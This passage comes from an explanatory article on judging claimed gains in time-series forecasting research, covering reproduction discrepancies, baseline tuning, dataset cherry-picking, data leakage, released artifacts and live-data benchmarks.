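Private help can still establish whether the published number is real. To keep that question separate from whether the paper alone is enough to reproduce it, the rebuilder should report the scores from before and after the correspondence, and publish the authors' answers. Raff suggests treating papers as "living" documents that authors update when readers ask questions, which would make the missing information public. The rebuilder should also ask how the authors chose any new value. If they suggested it only after seeing the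 mismatch, or chose it using test data, a match is much weaker evidence.

The authors' help also makes a continued mismatch more informative. Suppose their answers raise the chance of matching a true claim from 0.6 to 0.85, while the other inputs stay the same. A single mismatch then lowers the reader's confidence in the claim from 0.80 to 0.40, slightly more than two independent mismatches would without help.

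## What do discrepancies mean for claimed gains?

Readers usually care less about a new model's exact error than about whether it beats earlier models. A rebuild can miss the published error by several percent and still support the claimed gain if the gain is large compared with the discrepancy. Most gains in recent papers are small, however, so even a slight discrepancy can leave the claim undecided.

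### Typical gains are a few percent

*Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, March 2026), a critique, illustrates the usual style of reporting with a table comparing three unnamed methods from 2025 on ETTm1 and ETTm2, two datasets of electricity transformer readings taken every 15 minutes. At each horizon, the best method's MSE is 0.3% to 3.1% lower than the runner-up's, with a median difference of about 2%.

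On ETTm1, the method with the lowest MSE at all four horizons also has the highest MAE at three of them and ties for the highest at the fourth, so it would rank last if the field ranked models by MAE.

PhaseFormer, a recent small network that compares the same time of day across many days, shows a similar range. Its developers ran five competing models using each model's official code and a lookback of 720 steps. Ait Yahia and colleagues reprint the results, averaged over four horizons. The table compares PhaseFormer's MSE with the best competitor's on each dataset.

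| Dataset | PhaseFormer | Best competitor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.403 | 0.404 (TimeBase) | 0.2% |
| ETTh2 | 0.346 | 0.334 (FITS) | −3.6% |
| ETTm1 | 0.346 | 0.354 (PatchTST) | 2.3% |
| ETTm2 | 0.250 | 0.250 (TimeBase) | 0% |
| Weather | 0.223 | 0.223 (PatchTST) | 0% |
| Electricity | 0.160 | 0.165 (iTransformer) | 3.0% |
| Traffic | 0.386 | 0.394 (PatchTST) | 2.0% |

The results of FITS, a linear model that works on the frequencies in a series, vary more between datasets. *Self-Supervised Learning for Time Series* (2024), a critique of FITS, reports an MSE for FITS that is about 2% to 4% lower than PatchTST's on Weather and about 4% to 7% higher on Traffic.

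### Why a 10% match can't confirm a 3% gain

Let *g* be the claimed gain, so that the new model's published error is (1 − *g*) times the baseline's. If a rebuilt model has a discrepancy of *d*, its gain over the published baseline is

$$1-(1-g)(1+d).$$

The gain disappears when *d* reaches *g*/(1 − *g*), which is 3.1% for a claimed gain of 3%. The table shows how much of three claimed gains remains.

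| Discrepancy | Claimed gain 3% | Claimed gain 10% | Claimed gain 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 12.7% | 19.0% | 37.0% |
| none | 3.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| +3% | 0.1% | 7.3% | 27.9% |
| +10% | −6.7% | 1.0% | 23.0% |

A rebuild accurate only to within 10%, the tolerance Shen and colleagues used, could therefore make a model with a claimed 3% gain look 13% better than the baseline or 7% worse. The rebuild can't refute the gain either, because whatever caused the discrepancy might have raised the baseline's error just as much. A model with a 30% gain would still beat the baseline despite any discrepancy in the table.

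To check a claimed gain, the rebuilder can also train the baseline, using the same data loading and scoring code. Suppose a paper reports an MSE of 0.291, against 0.300 for the baseline, and the rebuilder rescales the data with the wrong standard deviation, which makes every squared error 21% larger. The rebuilt model scores 0.352, which looks 17% worse than the published baseline. But the retrained baseline scores 0.363 with the same mistake, so the gain is still 3%.

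How much this helps depends on how similarly the two models react to the rebuilder's mistakes. If each discrepancy has a standard deviation of *s*, and the correlation between them is ρ, the standard deviation of the measured gain is approximately

$$s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

If discrepancies change each model's error with a standard deviation of *s* = 5%, the standard deviation of the gain of one model over another is 7.1% when the changes are unrelated, 2.2% when their correlation is 0.9, and 0.7% when it is 0.99. A 3% gain is more than two standard deviations from zero only if the correlation is above about 0.96. Scaling the data by the wrong standard deviation produces a correlation that high, because it affects every model equally. Dropping the last batch may not, since it lowered PatchTST's error on ETTh2 much more than FEDformer's. Bugs in one model's network and variation between seeds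 don't cancel at all when models are compared.

In the 2025 version of their study, Brigato and colleagues retrained iTransformer and TimeXer, another attention-based network, and compared the results with those in the original papers. The table shows the MSEs, with ETT averaged over its four datasets.

| Dataset | iTransformer, published | TimeXer, published | TimeXer's gain | iTransformer, retrained | TimeXer, retrained | TimeXer's gain |
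|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | 0.383 | 0.363 | 5.2% | 0.344 | 0.346 | −0.6% |
| Electricity | 0.178 | 0.171 | 3.9% | 0.166 | 0.170 | −2.4% |
| Weather | 0.258 | 0.241 | 6.6% | 0.239 | 0.224 | 6.3% |

On Weather, both models' errors fell by about 7%, probably because Brigato and colleagues also searched over lookback lengths. TimeXer's lead hardly changed, but anyone who had retrained only iTransformer and compared its 0.239 with TimeXer's published 0.241 would have concluded that the older model was better. On ETT and Electricity, iTransformer improved more than TimeXer did, and TimeXer's lead disappeared.

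### How a gain can appear without a better model

DLinear's results show how much a baseline's score depends on how it is tuned. Brigato and colleagues collected its published MSEs on the Weather dataset at a horizon of 96. The MSE is 0.195 or 0.196 in papers that gave every model the same settings, and 0.176 in papers that tuned DLinear. Brigato and colleagues lowered it to 0.168 with their own search.

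A new model with an MSE of 0.172 would be 12% better, 2% better or 2% worse than DLinear, depending on which DLinear score its authors copied. Three papers report exactly 0.196 for DLinear. They may have copied it from one another, or they may have run the same code and got the same score, since DLinear's results barely vary between runs.

Authors who run the baseline themselves can still create a false gain by tuning only their own model. In the experiments by Brigato and colleagues, DLinear scored 0.198 with the common settings, so tuning alone reduced its error by 15%. Someone could rename the tuned version, compare it with the untuned one, and report a 15% gain without changing the model. That gain would be about five times PhaseFormer's largest in the table above.

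The lookback is often the most important setting. The 2023 TimesNet paper set it to 96 steps for every model to make the comparison fair, although the DLinear paper had already reported that DLinear underfits with fewer than 336. Abdelmalak (2025), in *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting*, notes that most methods are still compared at 96. For SparseTSF, a very small linear model, Ait Yahia and colleagues list an MSE on Electricity of 0.222 with 96 steps and 0.163 with 720, which is 27% lower.

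Using the same settings for every model can reverse a ranking. In the TSLib benchmark, which averages MSE over its datasets, iTransformer has a lower error than PatchTST (0.342 versus 0.373) when both use the same settings. After a separate hyperparameter search for each model, PatchTST has the lower error (0.305 versus 0.317).

Leaving out a strong competitor has a similar effect. N-BEATS came second in TSLib both with common settings and with separate searches, but Brigato and colleagues report that the papers on the recent winning models generally omit it.

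### What happened when other teams repeated the comparisons

Each of five prominent models looked like a clear advance in its own paper. PatchTST had the lowest MSE in 87.5% of its paper's comparisons, TimeXer in 85.7%, DLinear in 50%, and TimeMixer in 81% or 94%, depending on how the other models were tuned. iTransformer had the lowest MSE in 33%, but its paper averaged over horizons and combined the four ETT datasets into one, which raised the figure to 71%.

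In *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 14 datasets, training about 5,000 networks to find good settings. They found that slight changes to the setup or the error measure drastically weaken the common belief that newly published models advance the state of the art.

The 2025 version covered the five models above, with more than 3,500 trained networks. Brigato and colleagues allowed 40 trials per search and chose settings by validation error. The models' average ranks by MSE were between 2.93 and 3.21; if all five were equally good, each would have an average rank of 3.

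On average MSE, however, iTransformer led with 0.57, and the next best model had 0.71. Almost all of that lead came from one dataset of medical recordings, MotorImagery. Without it, iTransformer had 0.48 and the other models had between 0.49 and 0.51. On six common datasets, the top model depended on which horizon was dropped. TimeXer came first without the 96-step or the 192-step horizon, DLinear without the 336-step horizon, and iTransformer without the 720-step horizon.

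They then built a sixth model, iPatch, to show how easily a new method can appear to be the best. It had the best average rank of the six and the second-best average MSE, which would be enough to claim an improvement in many papers. But a Friedman test, which checks whether average ranks differ more than chance would explain, gave a p-value of 0.95. The ranking is therefore little evidence that iPatch is better, though the models may not be equally good, since 14 datasets are too few to reveal small differences.

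The claim that iPatch is significantly better than iTransformer is based on its wins on 11 of 14 datasets. The reported p-value is 0.05, but an exact two-sided sign test gives 0.057. None of the other 14 pairwise comparisons came that close to significance, so chance is a reasonable explanation here too.

#### Linear models against transformers

DLinear came from an earlier challenge to published gains. In 2022, Zeng and colleagues compared simple linear models with then-current transformers, which are networks built around attention. Between them, the linear models beat Informer, Autoformer, FEDformer and two others.

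Later results have been mixed. PatchTST, a newer transformer, beat DLinear in most of its own paper's comparisons. When Brigato and colleagues retrained both, PatchTST won on eight datasets and DLinear on six. In the PhaseFormer results, three very small linear models had MSEs of 0.410 to 0.418 on Traffic, about 4% to 6% higher than PatchTST's 0.394.

Linear models have also improved. Huang, Xu and Darlow (2026) report that theirs beat transformers and other networks on six of eight benchmarks. They tuned their models extensively, so the comparison is fair only if the networks were tuned to a similar extent.

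Ait Yahia and colleagues also fitted linear models by solving for the best weights directly, without training a network. On ETTh1 at a horizon of 720, one of these models, with 900 weights, has an MSE of 0.426. TStruct, a network from 2026, averages 0.427 over five seeds. The two models may have used different lookbacks, so this doesn't settle which is better, but any paper claiming a gain on ETTh1 should include a baseline this easy to compute.

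#### Boosted trees against deep networks

*Do We Really Need Deep Learning Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Elsayed, Thyssens and colleagues, 2021) compared XGBoost, a boosted decision tree method, with eight models from papers published between 2016 and 2020. The main change was to give the trees the same kind of input a network gets, a window of past values plus calendar information.

They trained four of the eight models: LSTNet, TRMF and DARNN on four common datasets, and DeepGlo on most of them. They copied published scores for DeepAR, DeepState and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT). Their stated policy was to replicate well-documented models that had no code, but they also copied the scores for DAQFF, an air-quality network without code, instead of rebuilding it.

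The table shows the ND for the trees and the three copied models.

| Dataset | DeepAR | DeepState | TFT | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| Traffic | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.095 | 0.148 |

Rounding alone could account for the trees' apparent 4% lead over DeepAR on Electricity. DeepAR's own paper gives its score as 0.07, which could stand for anything from 0.065 to 0.075, and the lead is in doubt if the 0.070 used in the comparison is that number with a zero added. The trees' 13% lead on Traffic is harder to dismiss, but it still depends on both teams having used the same protocol.

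TFT beats the trees by 18% and 36%. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge this in the text but claim in their abstract that the trees outperform every deep model they evaluated.

Running a baseline doesn't guarantee a fair score either. In Elsayed and colleagues' experiments, LSTNet has an ND of 0.997 on Electricity, compared with 0.099 for the trees. A forecast of zero for every hour would score 1, so their LSTNet had probably failed to train properly. They noticed the poor results and added a comparison with LSTNet's published scores on two datasets from the LSTNet paper. The trees lead by only 2% on solar energy and 16% on exchange rates in that comparison.

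Their broader point still holds, since a carefully prepared simple method was competitive with most of these networks.

#### Choosing the datasets

Even if every score is correct, authors can influence the ranking through their choice of datasets. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ran 13 methods on 13 datasets and ranked them by percentage error (sMAPE) on every subset of a given size. Six of the methods (46%) rank first on at least one of the 715 possible subsets of four datasets, and ten (77%) rank in the top three on at least one.

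Depending on which three datasets are chosen, any of seven methods can come first. Using six datasets instead of three reduces the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. But TCN, a convolutional network whose results across all 13 datasets range from best to worst, can still come first on a well-chosen set of six.

These figures show what is possible but don't measure how often it happens. Roque and colleagues chose the subsets after seeing the results. Papers on long-horizon forecasting mostly use the same eight or so benchmarks, so their authors have less freedom to choose. Those benchmarks can still favour a particular kind of model, and authors can drop one or two without attracting much attention.

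#### Is a smaller error a better forecast?

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto ask what has improved when a model lowers its MSE by 0.003. In physical units, the improvement is usually very small. For example, oil temperature in ETTh1 has a standard deviation of 9.18 degrees in the training period, so lowering the MSE from 0.404 to 0.401 would reduce the root mean squared error from 5.83 to 5.81 degrees.

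They argue that papers should also report whether forecasts preserve trends and seasonal patterns and help with the decisions people base on them. They would also like papers to report errors for individual windows, because an average can hide a few unusual ones. Reporting these errors would have revealed that the final windows of ETTh2 are unusually hard.

Their paper includes no experiment showing that models with lower MSE are less useful in practice, so this part of the critique rests on argument alone. Rebuilding a model wouldn't settle it either, because a gain of 0.003 can be reproducible and still not matter to anyone who operates a transformer.

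### Gains that have held up

N-BEATS shows that a gain of about 3% can be well supported. Its combined ensemble scored 0.795 on OWA, the main measure in the M4 competition, compared with 0.821 for the competition's winner. This lead of 0.026, or 3.2%, is larger than the winner's 0.017 lead over the runner-up. In the text, Oreshkin and colleagues attribute the 0.795 to their generic model, but their table lists 0.797 for that model, a lead of 0.024.

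The two methods were compared by subtracting the winner's sMAPE from that of N-BEATS on each series and testing whether the average difference was zero. Both methods have larger errors on hard series, so the subtraction removes most of the variation in difficulty. For quarterly macroeconomic series, the average difference is −0.712 with a standard error of 0.060, so the error of N-BEATS is lower by almost 12 standard errors.

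They repeated this for 31 groups defined by frequency and subject. N-BEATS is significantly better in 18 of them at the 99% level. It is clearly worse on monthly microeconomic series, where its error is 0.338 higher with a standard error of 0.034. In the other 12 groups the difference isn't significant.

The standard errors are probably too small, because series from the same period can share economic shocks. The test data were also public when N-BEATS appeared, whereas the winner had to submit forecasts before anyone outside the organising team knew the true values. Copying the winner's score was still legitimate here, because the competition had fixed the data, the split and the scoring rule for everyone.

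When Chatigny and colleagues reran the model, its OWA differed from the published figure by 0.002, a thirteenth of the published lead over the competition winner. A model rebuilt from the paper would probably be less accurate, but it would still beat the winner even if its OWA were 2% higher than published.

Independent benchmarks also support N-BEATS. It has second-place results in TSLib, and its successor, NHITS, ties with the classical method ETS for the best median rank in the study by Roque and colleagues. ETS is more consistent, since NHITS ranks as low as tenth on some datasets.

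A test by former sceptics gives broader support to deep learning. In 2018, Makridakis and colleagues concluded that machine learning methods were less accurate than statistical ones. In *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) then tested four kinds of network, including DeepAR, on every series in the M3 competition. They trained 50 networks of each kind and took the median forecast.

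These combinations beat most of the standard methods, especially on monthly series and at longer horizons, but they needed far more computing time. The result supports using large ensembles but doesn't show that a single DeepAR network would do as well. DeepAR has some of the worst ranks in the study by Roque and colleagues.

Some gains are so large that a 10% discrepancy wouldn't erase them. On Traffic at a horizon of 96, repeating the previous day's values gives an MSE of 1.217, while the linear model fitted by Ait Yahia and colleagues gives 0.385, which is 68% lower. On MotorImagery, iTransformer's error in the 2025 study by Brigato and colleagues is 54% lower than the next best model's. No such gain exists on Exchange, a dataset of currency rates, where repeating the last value beats every linear model that Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted.

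The evidence that deep networks can beat simple forecasts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that each year's new networks beat the previous year's. The survey *Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Epifani, Falcetta and Roveri, 2026) similarly concludes that no method is best everywhere and that the right choice depends on context.

### A rule for reading a gain

The baselines are the first thing to check, because how a paper treats them determines how large a gain must be to be credible. The thresholds below are rough because the 15% comes from a single model on a single dataset, and the 3% assumes five runs per model with a typical spread between seeds.

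| Baselines | Gain | Reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Copied, or run without tuning | under about 15% | undecided |
| Copied, or run without tuning | larger | probably real, but its size is uncertain |
| Run and tuned like the new model | under about 3% | needs several seeds or a paired test |
| Run and tuned like the new model | larger | probably real on that dataset |

Scores from a competition with a fixed test set and scoring rule don't belong in the first two rows, even though later authors copy those scores.

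The next check is how many datasets show the gain. If two models were equally good, each would win on a given dataset half the time. To pass a two-sided sign test at the 5% level, a new model has to win on seven of seven datasets, or on at least 12 of 14. Winning on four of four isn't enough, because one of two equally good models would win all four one time in eight. The four ETT datasets are also so similar that wins on them shouldn't count as independent.

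By this rule, PhaseFormer's overall lead is unproven. Its developers ran the baselines themselves with the same lookback, which is better than copying scores. But against the best competitor on each dataset, PhaseFormer wins on four, ties on two and loses on one, and no win is larger than 3%. Its results on Electricity and Traffic are the most promising and worth repeating with several seeds.

The paper gives about 1,156 parameters for PhaseFormer on Traffic, but the released script builds a network with about 276,000 for three of the four horizons. Ait Yahia and colleagues couldn't determine which version produced the published scores. Size seems to make almost no difference at the shortest horizon, where versions with 1,700 and 37,000 parameters have MSEs of 0.361 and 0.360. But the paper claims an advantage of only 0.008 on Traffic, so anyone rebuilding the model from the paper alone should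 train both sizes at every horizon, alongside PatchTST, before deciding whether that advantage is real.

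## What can be checked without rebuilding the model?

Rebuilding even a small network can take days, and you may learn little about the paper if the results don't match. Some quicker checks need only the paper and the public data. Others need the authors to release something other than code, such as their forecasts or trained weights, or to let outsiders send data to the model.

### Arithmetic on published tables

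A reader can start with a naive forecast, such as one that repeats last week's values, because its score depends only on the data and the protocol. If the reader's score differs from the one the paper reports for that forecast, the paper has probably left out part of its protocol.

Comparing a model with a naive forecast can also show that an error measure doesn't separate good models from bad ones. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, tested Chronos on daily rainfall. Chronos is a family of foundation models, which are networks that developers train once on a large collection of series and then apply to new series without further training. About 73% of the days were dry, so the model's median forecast was usually zero. Forecasting zero every day gives a mean absolute scaled error (MASE) of 0.6398, and a Chronos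 model with 46 million parameters also scored 0.6398, so a good MASE on data like this is not evidence of a good model.

A reader can check the number of test forecasts with a calendar. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026) forecasts the carbon intensity of electricity (grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour) in nine Nordic market zones. Each forecast starts at midnight and covers the next 96 hours. The last one that fits in 2025 starts on 27 December, which gives 361 forecasts per zone, the same number as in the paper.

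Readers can easily recompute an average when a paper also reports the individual values. Averaging the errors for the nine zones confirms Nicolaysen's overall errors of 7.56% for SARIMA, a classical statistical model, and 6.21% for the best foundation model. The zone errors also show that one zone in southern Sweden accounts for 39% of the improvement, which falls from 1.35 to 0.92 percentage points without that zone.

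Sometimes the parts need different weights. When the N-BEATS team recomputed the M3 average of EXP, a rival method, it used the competition's rule:

$$\mathrm{sMAPE}=\frac{\sum_g N_g\,\mathrm{sMAPE}_g}{\sum_g N_g},\qquad N_g=\text{number of series}\times\text{horizon}.$$

| Group | Series | Horizon | Weight | EXP | N-BEATS, generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 645 | 6 | 3,870 | 16.39 | 16.2 |
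| Quarterly | 756 | 8 | 6,048 | 8.98 | 8.92 |
| Monthly | 1,428 | 18 | 25,704 | 13.43 | 13.19 |
| Other | 174 | 8 | 1,392 | 5.46 | 4.19 |
| All | 3,003 | | 37,014 | 12.71 | 12.47 |

Monthly series make up 48% of the collection but carry 69% of the weight. The same formula reproduces the average to within 0.01 for every method in the N-BEATS table that has results for all groups.

Comparing tables from different papers can expose copying errors. The published N-BEATS scores used to judge Chatigny and colleagues' rerun seem to have their labels swapped. In the original table, the yearly score of 0.765 belongs to the generic version and 0.758 to the interpretable one. With the labels corrected, the largest difference between the rerun's group scores and the published ones falls from 2% to 1.3%.

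Tables of average ranks can be checked with arithmetic. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ranks 12 forecasting methods on ten datasets, so the 12 average ranks must add up to 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78, and each must be a multiple of 0.1, or of 0.05 if two methods tied. The published ranks pass both tests for all three error measures. The paper also reports how often each method beats the others, but apart from ties this equals (12 − average rank)/11, so it adds no new evidence.

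Checks like these can expose a wrong number. They can't confirm that the model in the paper produced the right ones.

### What authors can release instead of code

#### Forecast files

A forecast file contains the model's predictions for the test windows. A reader can use it to recompute the published error, apply other error measures and compare two models window by window. It also shows which windows the authors scored, so a reader would notice immediately if they had dropped the last batch.

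Size is sometimes an obstacle to releasing forecasts. At a horizon of 720 hours, the full file holds about 11 million numbers (44 megabytes) for ETTh2's seven series and about 1.7 billion (7 gigabytes) for the 862 sensors in the newer Traffic dataset. Authors could instead release only the forecasts that start at midnight, which would cut the file to about a twenty-fourth of its size.

The main weakness of checking a forecast file is that the true values of a public test set are also public. Someone could take an older model's forecasts and move each one 5% closer to the true value. This would lower the MSE by 9.75% (0.95² = 0.9025), and the errors would still look natural. Readers can therefore use a forecast file to check the arithmetic behind the reported errors, but not where the forecasts came from, unless the authors published the file before the true values existed.

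#### Trained weights

Weights are harder to fake because the reader generates the forecasts from them. The reader can also try the model on new data, often with little computation. Nicolaysen needed between 0.14 and 1.8 seconds to forecast all nine zones with a foundation model on an ordinary Apple M1 computer.

A network may score well because it trained on the test period, and this is hard to detect from the weights. Yang and colleagues compared 299 windows from rain gauges in the Chronos training files with 300 windows from nearby gauges not in those files. Four statistical tests for recognising training data did no better than guessing at telling the two groups apart. The tests worked when the researchers planted exact copies in the training data, but most of the models had to see a copy 8 to 80 times before the tests could detect it. Chronos had probably seen each day of the rainfall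 records only about once.

Having seen the data helped the model only slightly in this case. After adjusting for the difficulty of the windows, the researchers put the benefit at no more than 5.2% of the model's training loss, or 5.7% when they allowed for nearby gauges recording the same storms. These upper bounds apply to one model family and one kind of data, and they are larger than many claimed gains, although training loss and MSE aren't directly comparable.

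#### Training logs

Most training software can record the loss after each pass, the learning rate, the model's size and the computing time. These records would supply many of the details that people rebuilding a model lack. For example, the logged model size would show whether RhyMix has 40,269 parameters.

Logs can also show that a model trained on too much data. With a lookback and horizon of 96 hours each, the ETTh1 training period contains 8,449 windows, or 265 batches of 32. If the log shows 355 batches per pass, the authors probably included the validation period, which would raise the number of windows to 11,329. But a log is usually a text file that anyone can edit, and even an unedited log may not show that the authors decomposed the series before splitting it.

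#### Access through an API

Authors can also keep the model on their own server and let others send it data through an API. The LiveHouse-TS benchmark supports this option. It sends the server the past values, the frequency, the horizon and a meaningless series label, and the server returns a forecast. The benchmark doesn't download the weights or run the owner's code.

Testing a model hosted on a server measures the accuracy of whatever is running there, which may not be the model in the paper. The owner can replace the model or add an ensemble without telling anyone. Sending the same request every week helps detect such changes, because a different answer suggests that the model has changed, at least if it doesn't sample at random.

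Even if the name of a public series is hidden, a program could recognise the series from a few dozen values and look up what came next. Testing a model through an API therefore provides weak evidence on old public data and much better evidence on future data.

### A proposal for checking logs and scores

Hicsonmez and colleagues proposed in September 2026 that machine learning conferences check some of this material during peer review. Authors would submit the logs of their main experiments, and reviewers would judge whether the logs fit the paper. Once that was established, authors would also submit their models' outputs with a short program that computes the scores. A reviewer would run the program and compare the scores with those in the paper. The conference would publish the verdict, which could also be "inconclusive" or "unavailable".

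Five experienced reviewers tried the score check on two examples. A short script that used only public libraries took them about 5 minutes on average, and a longer one with its own error measure took 45 to 60 minutes. Most forecasting papers should take close to 5 minutes to check, because MSE and MAE need only a few lines of code.

The trial measured only time, so we don't know how many wrong results reviewers would catch. The researchers admit that authors could forge the output files and that logs can't fully rule out leakage, altered datasets or programs that look up the answers. They expect the procedure mainly to prevent honest mistakes and make fraud somewhat harder. In forecasting, it would probably catch dropped windows and wrong averages but miss most leaks in preprocessing.

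The researchers also describe a stronger option, in which authors upload their code, data and model to a secure independent server. The server would run everything and report the results, and a language model would search the code for tricks such as stored answers. This would suit companies that refuse to publish their code, but the researchers consider it too expensive and complicated for the near future.

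### Testing on data that did not exist yet

Leakage from the test period is impossible if the forecasts are fixed before the true values exist. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a public platform built on this rule. It sends participants the latest values of electricity load, generation and price series, and it accepts forecasts only until the next value is due, at most an hour later. Grid operators sometimes revise their figures, so the platform keeps old versions of the data. It publishes an archive of the forecasts every quarter.

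A weaker form of the test uses data recorded after the model's release, but runs the model only after the data had been recorded. Nicolaysen did this with two versions of Timestral, which Mistral AI released on 15 October 2026, and with the older Chronos-2. Before running them, Nicolaysen fixed the analysis plan and gave it a timestamp that outsiders can verify, so the analysis could not have been chosen afterwards to suit the results.

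On the 2025 data, which they might have seen in training, the models had percentage errors 1.0 to 1.3 points lower than those of the two older methods. On 14 daily forecasts from 16 October onwards, their errors were 0.7 to 1.3 points lower. The plan's estimate was that 14 forecasts could reliably reveal only differences of about 3 points or more, so Nicolaysen reported the result as undetermined, even though four of the six comparisons were statistically significant. By the same formula, detecting a difference of 1.3 points takes about 45 daily forecasts and detecting 1 point takes about 70, so a useful test can take two months or more.

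New data can also be poor. In one Norwegian zone, the carbon intensity stayed at exactly 24 grams throughout the test, so nearly every model had an error of zero. In another, 54.5% of the "true" values were interpolated because the originals were missing.

A change in error on new data doesn't show how much leakage contributed to the old score, because the two periods may differ in difficulty. In the rainfall study by Yang and colleagues, recent data was easier to forecast than old data, and a simple statistic could tell the two periods apart without a model. Testing a model that can't have seen either period helps separate leakage from a change in difficulty. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) tested two language models on web search trends from before and after June 2024, when their training data ended. The language models' errors rose by about 13%, while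 those of two forecasting models whose training data excluded both periods changed by less than 2%. This suggests that the language models had benefited from knowing the earlier period.

### Do rankings survive on live data?

Wen and colleagues compared how eight foundation models ranked on three fixed benchmarks and on live data from June 2026, and report that the benchmark rankings did not hold on the live data. All three benchmarks put Chronos-2 first, followed by TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. The table shows average ranks among the 12 methods in the live test, where 1 is best. RMSE evaluates a single forecast value, while the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates the whole predicted distribution. The fixed rankings also use CRPS.

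| Model | RMSE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| TiRex | 4.00 | 7.05 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| ARIMA (classical) | 7.45 | 8.70 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |

The three usual leaders still rank highest by RMSE, but the order is nearly reversed by CRPS. Wen and colleagues conclude that these three models estimate uncertainty badly on live data. The benchmark's software could also be the cause. It converts every model's output to a common format, and when a model returns only a single value, the software either treats that value as certain or constructs an approximate distribution. If the conversion lost the three leaders' uncertainty estimates, they would rank well by RMSE and poorly by CRPS, as they did.

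Later results also make the reversal less convincing. Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS each led the weekly CRPS rankings at some point in weeks 27 to 30, and three of them had done badly in June. The June ranking also covers only ten of the benchmark's 17 datasets, because the other seven had gaps.

In *TS-Arena*'s 2025 results, by contrast, Chronos-2 comes first, narrowly ahead of TiRex and Moirai-2.0, and all the leading foundation models easily beat the naive forecasts. These results come from a backtest, in which the researchers ran each model retrospectively on data from after its release. The models' average errors also cover different periods, because Chronos-2 entered only in October while others ran all year. The main ranking avoids this problem by comparing each pair of models only on rounds that both entered.

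The evidence doesn't yet show that live tests generally overturn fixed rankings. *Impermanent* (2026), which forecasts activity on GitHub, may eventually help settle this because it tracks how stable rankings are over time. Generating new variations of old data is not a substitute for live tests. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) regenerated the artificial changes in one benchmark ten times and found almost identical rankings, but the underlying series were the same each time.

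### Closed commercial forecasters

Some companies sell forecasts from models that outsiders can't inspect. TimeGPT's customers, for example, can measure its accuracy through an API but can't examine its training data, so a good score on an old public dataset, which the model may have trained on, is weak evidence. Releasing the weights solves only part of this problem. Timestral's weights are public, but Mistral AI's repository has no information about what data the model trained on or when that data ended.

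A customer of a forecasting service can still run a fair test on future data. The customer chooses the series, horizon and baselines in advance, requests a forecast every day, and stores each one before the outcome is known. The baselines should include last week's values and a tuned linear model. After two or three months, the customer will know whether the service beats the baselines on the series that matter to the business.

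Testing on private historical data is quicker, because the company can't have trained on a shop's unpublished sales records unless the shop sent them earlier. But related series in the training data, such as another retailer's sales from the same weeks, may still have leaked information about the shop's sales. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding related series from the test period to a small network's training data changed its error by about 12% on average.

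Accuracy on future data may be enough for a customer, but it doesn't support a scientific claim that a particular part of the design made the forecasts better, because nobody outside the company can retrain the model without that part.

### Which evidence settles which claim

A claim that a new layer lowers the MSE on the Texas load series from 0.33 to 0.30 has four parts. In the table, "settled" means the evidence is normally enough to answer the question for the data tested, and "partly settled" means it can expose some errors or provide some support.

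The entries assume the checker makes full use of the evidence. With a rebuild or the full code, this includes tuning the baselines and retraining without the new layer. The fresh-data column assumes a long enough test and some way to run the model, such as weights or an API. None of this evidence can fully establish whether the original protocol was clean, because even complete code doesn't show how many failed runs the authors discarded.

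| Part of the claim | Paper and data | Rebuild | Forecast files | Weights | Full code | Fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, trained as described, scores 0.30 | partly settled | partly settled | partly settled | partly settled | settled | untouched |
| The protocol was clean | partly settled | partly settled | partly settled | partly settled | partly settled | partly settled |
| The model beats fair baselines | partly settled | partly settled | partly settled | partly settled | settled | settled |
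| The new layer causes the gain | untouched | partly settled | untouched | untouched | settled | untouched |
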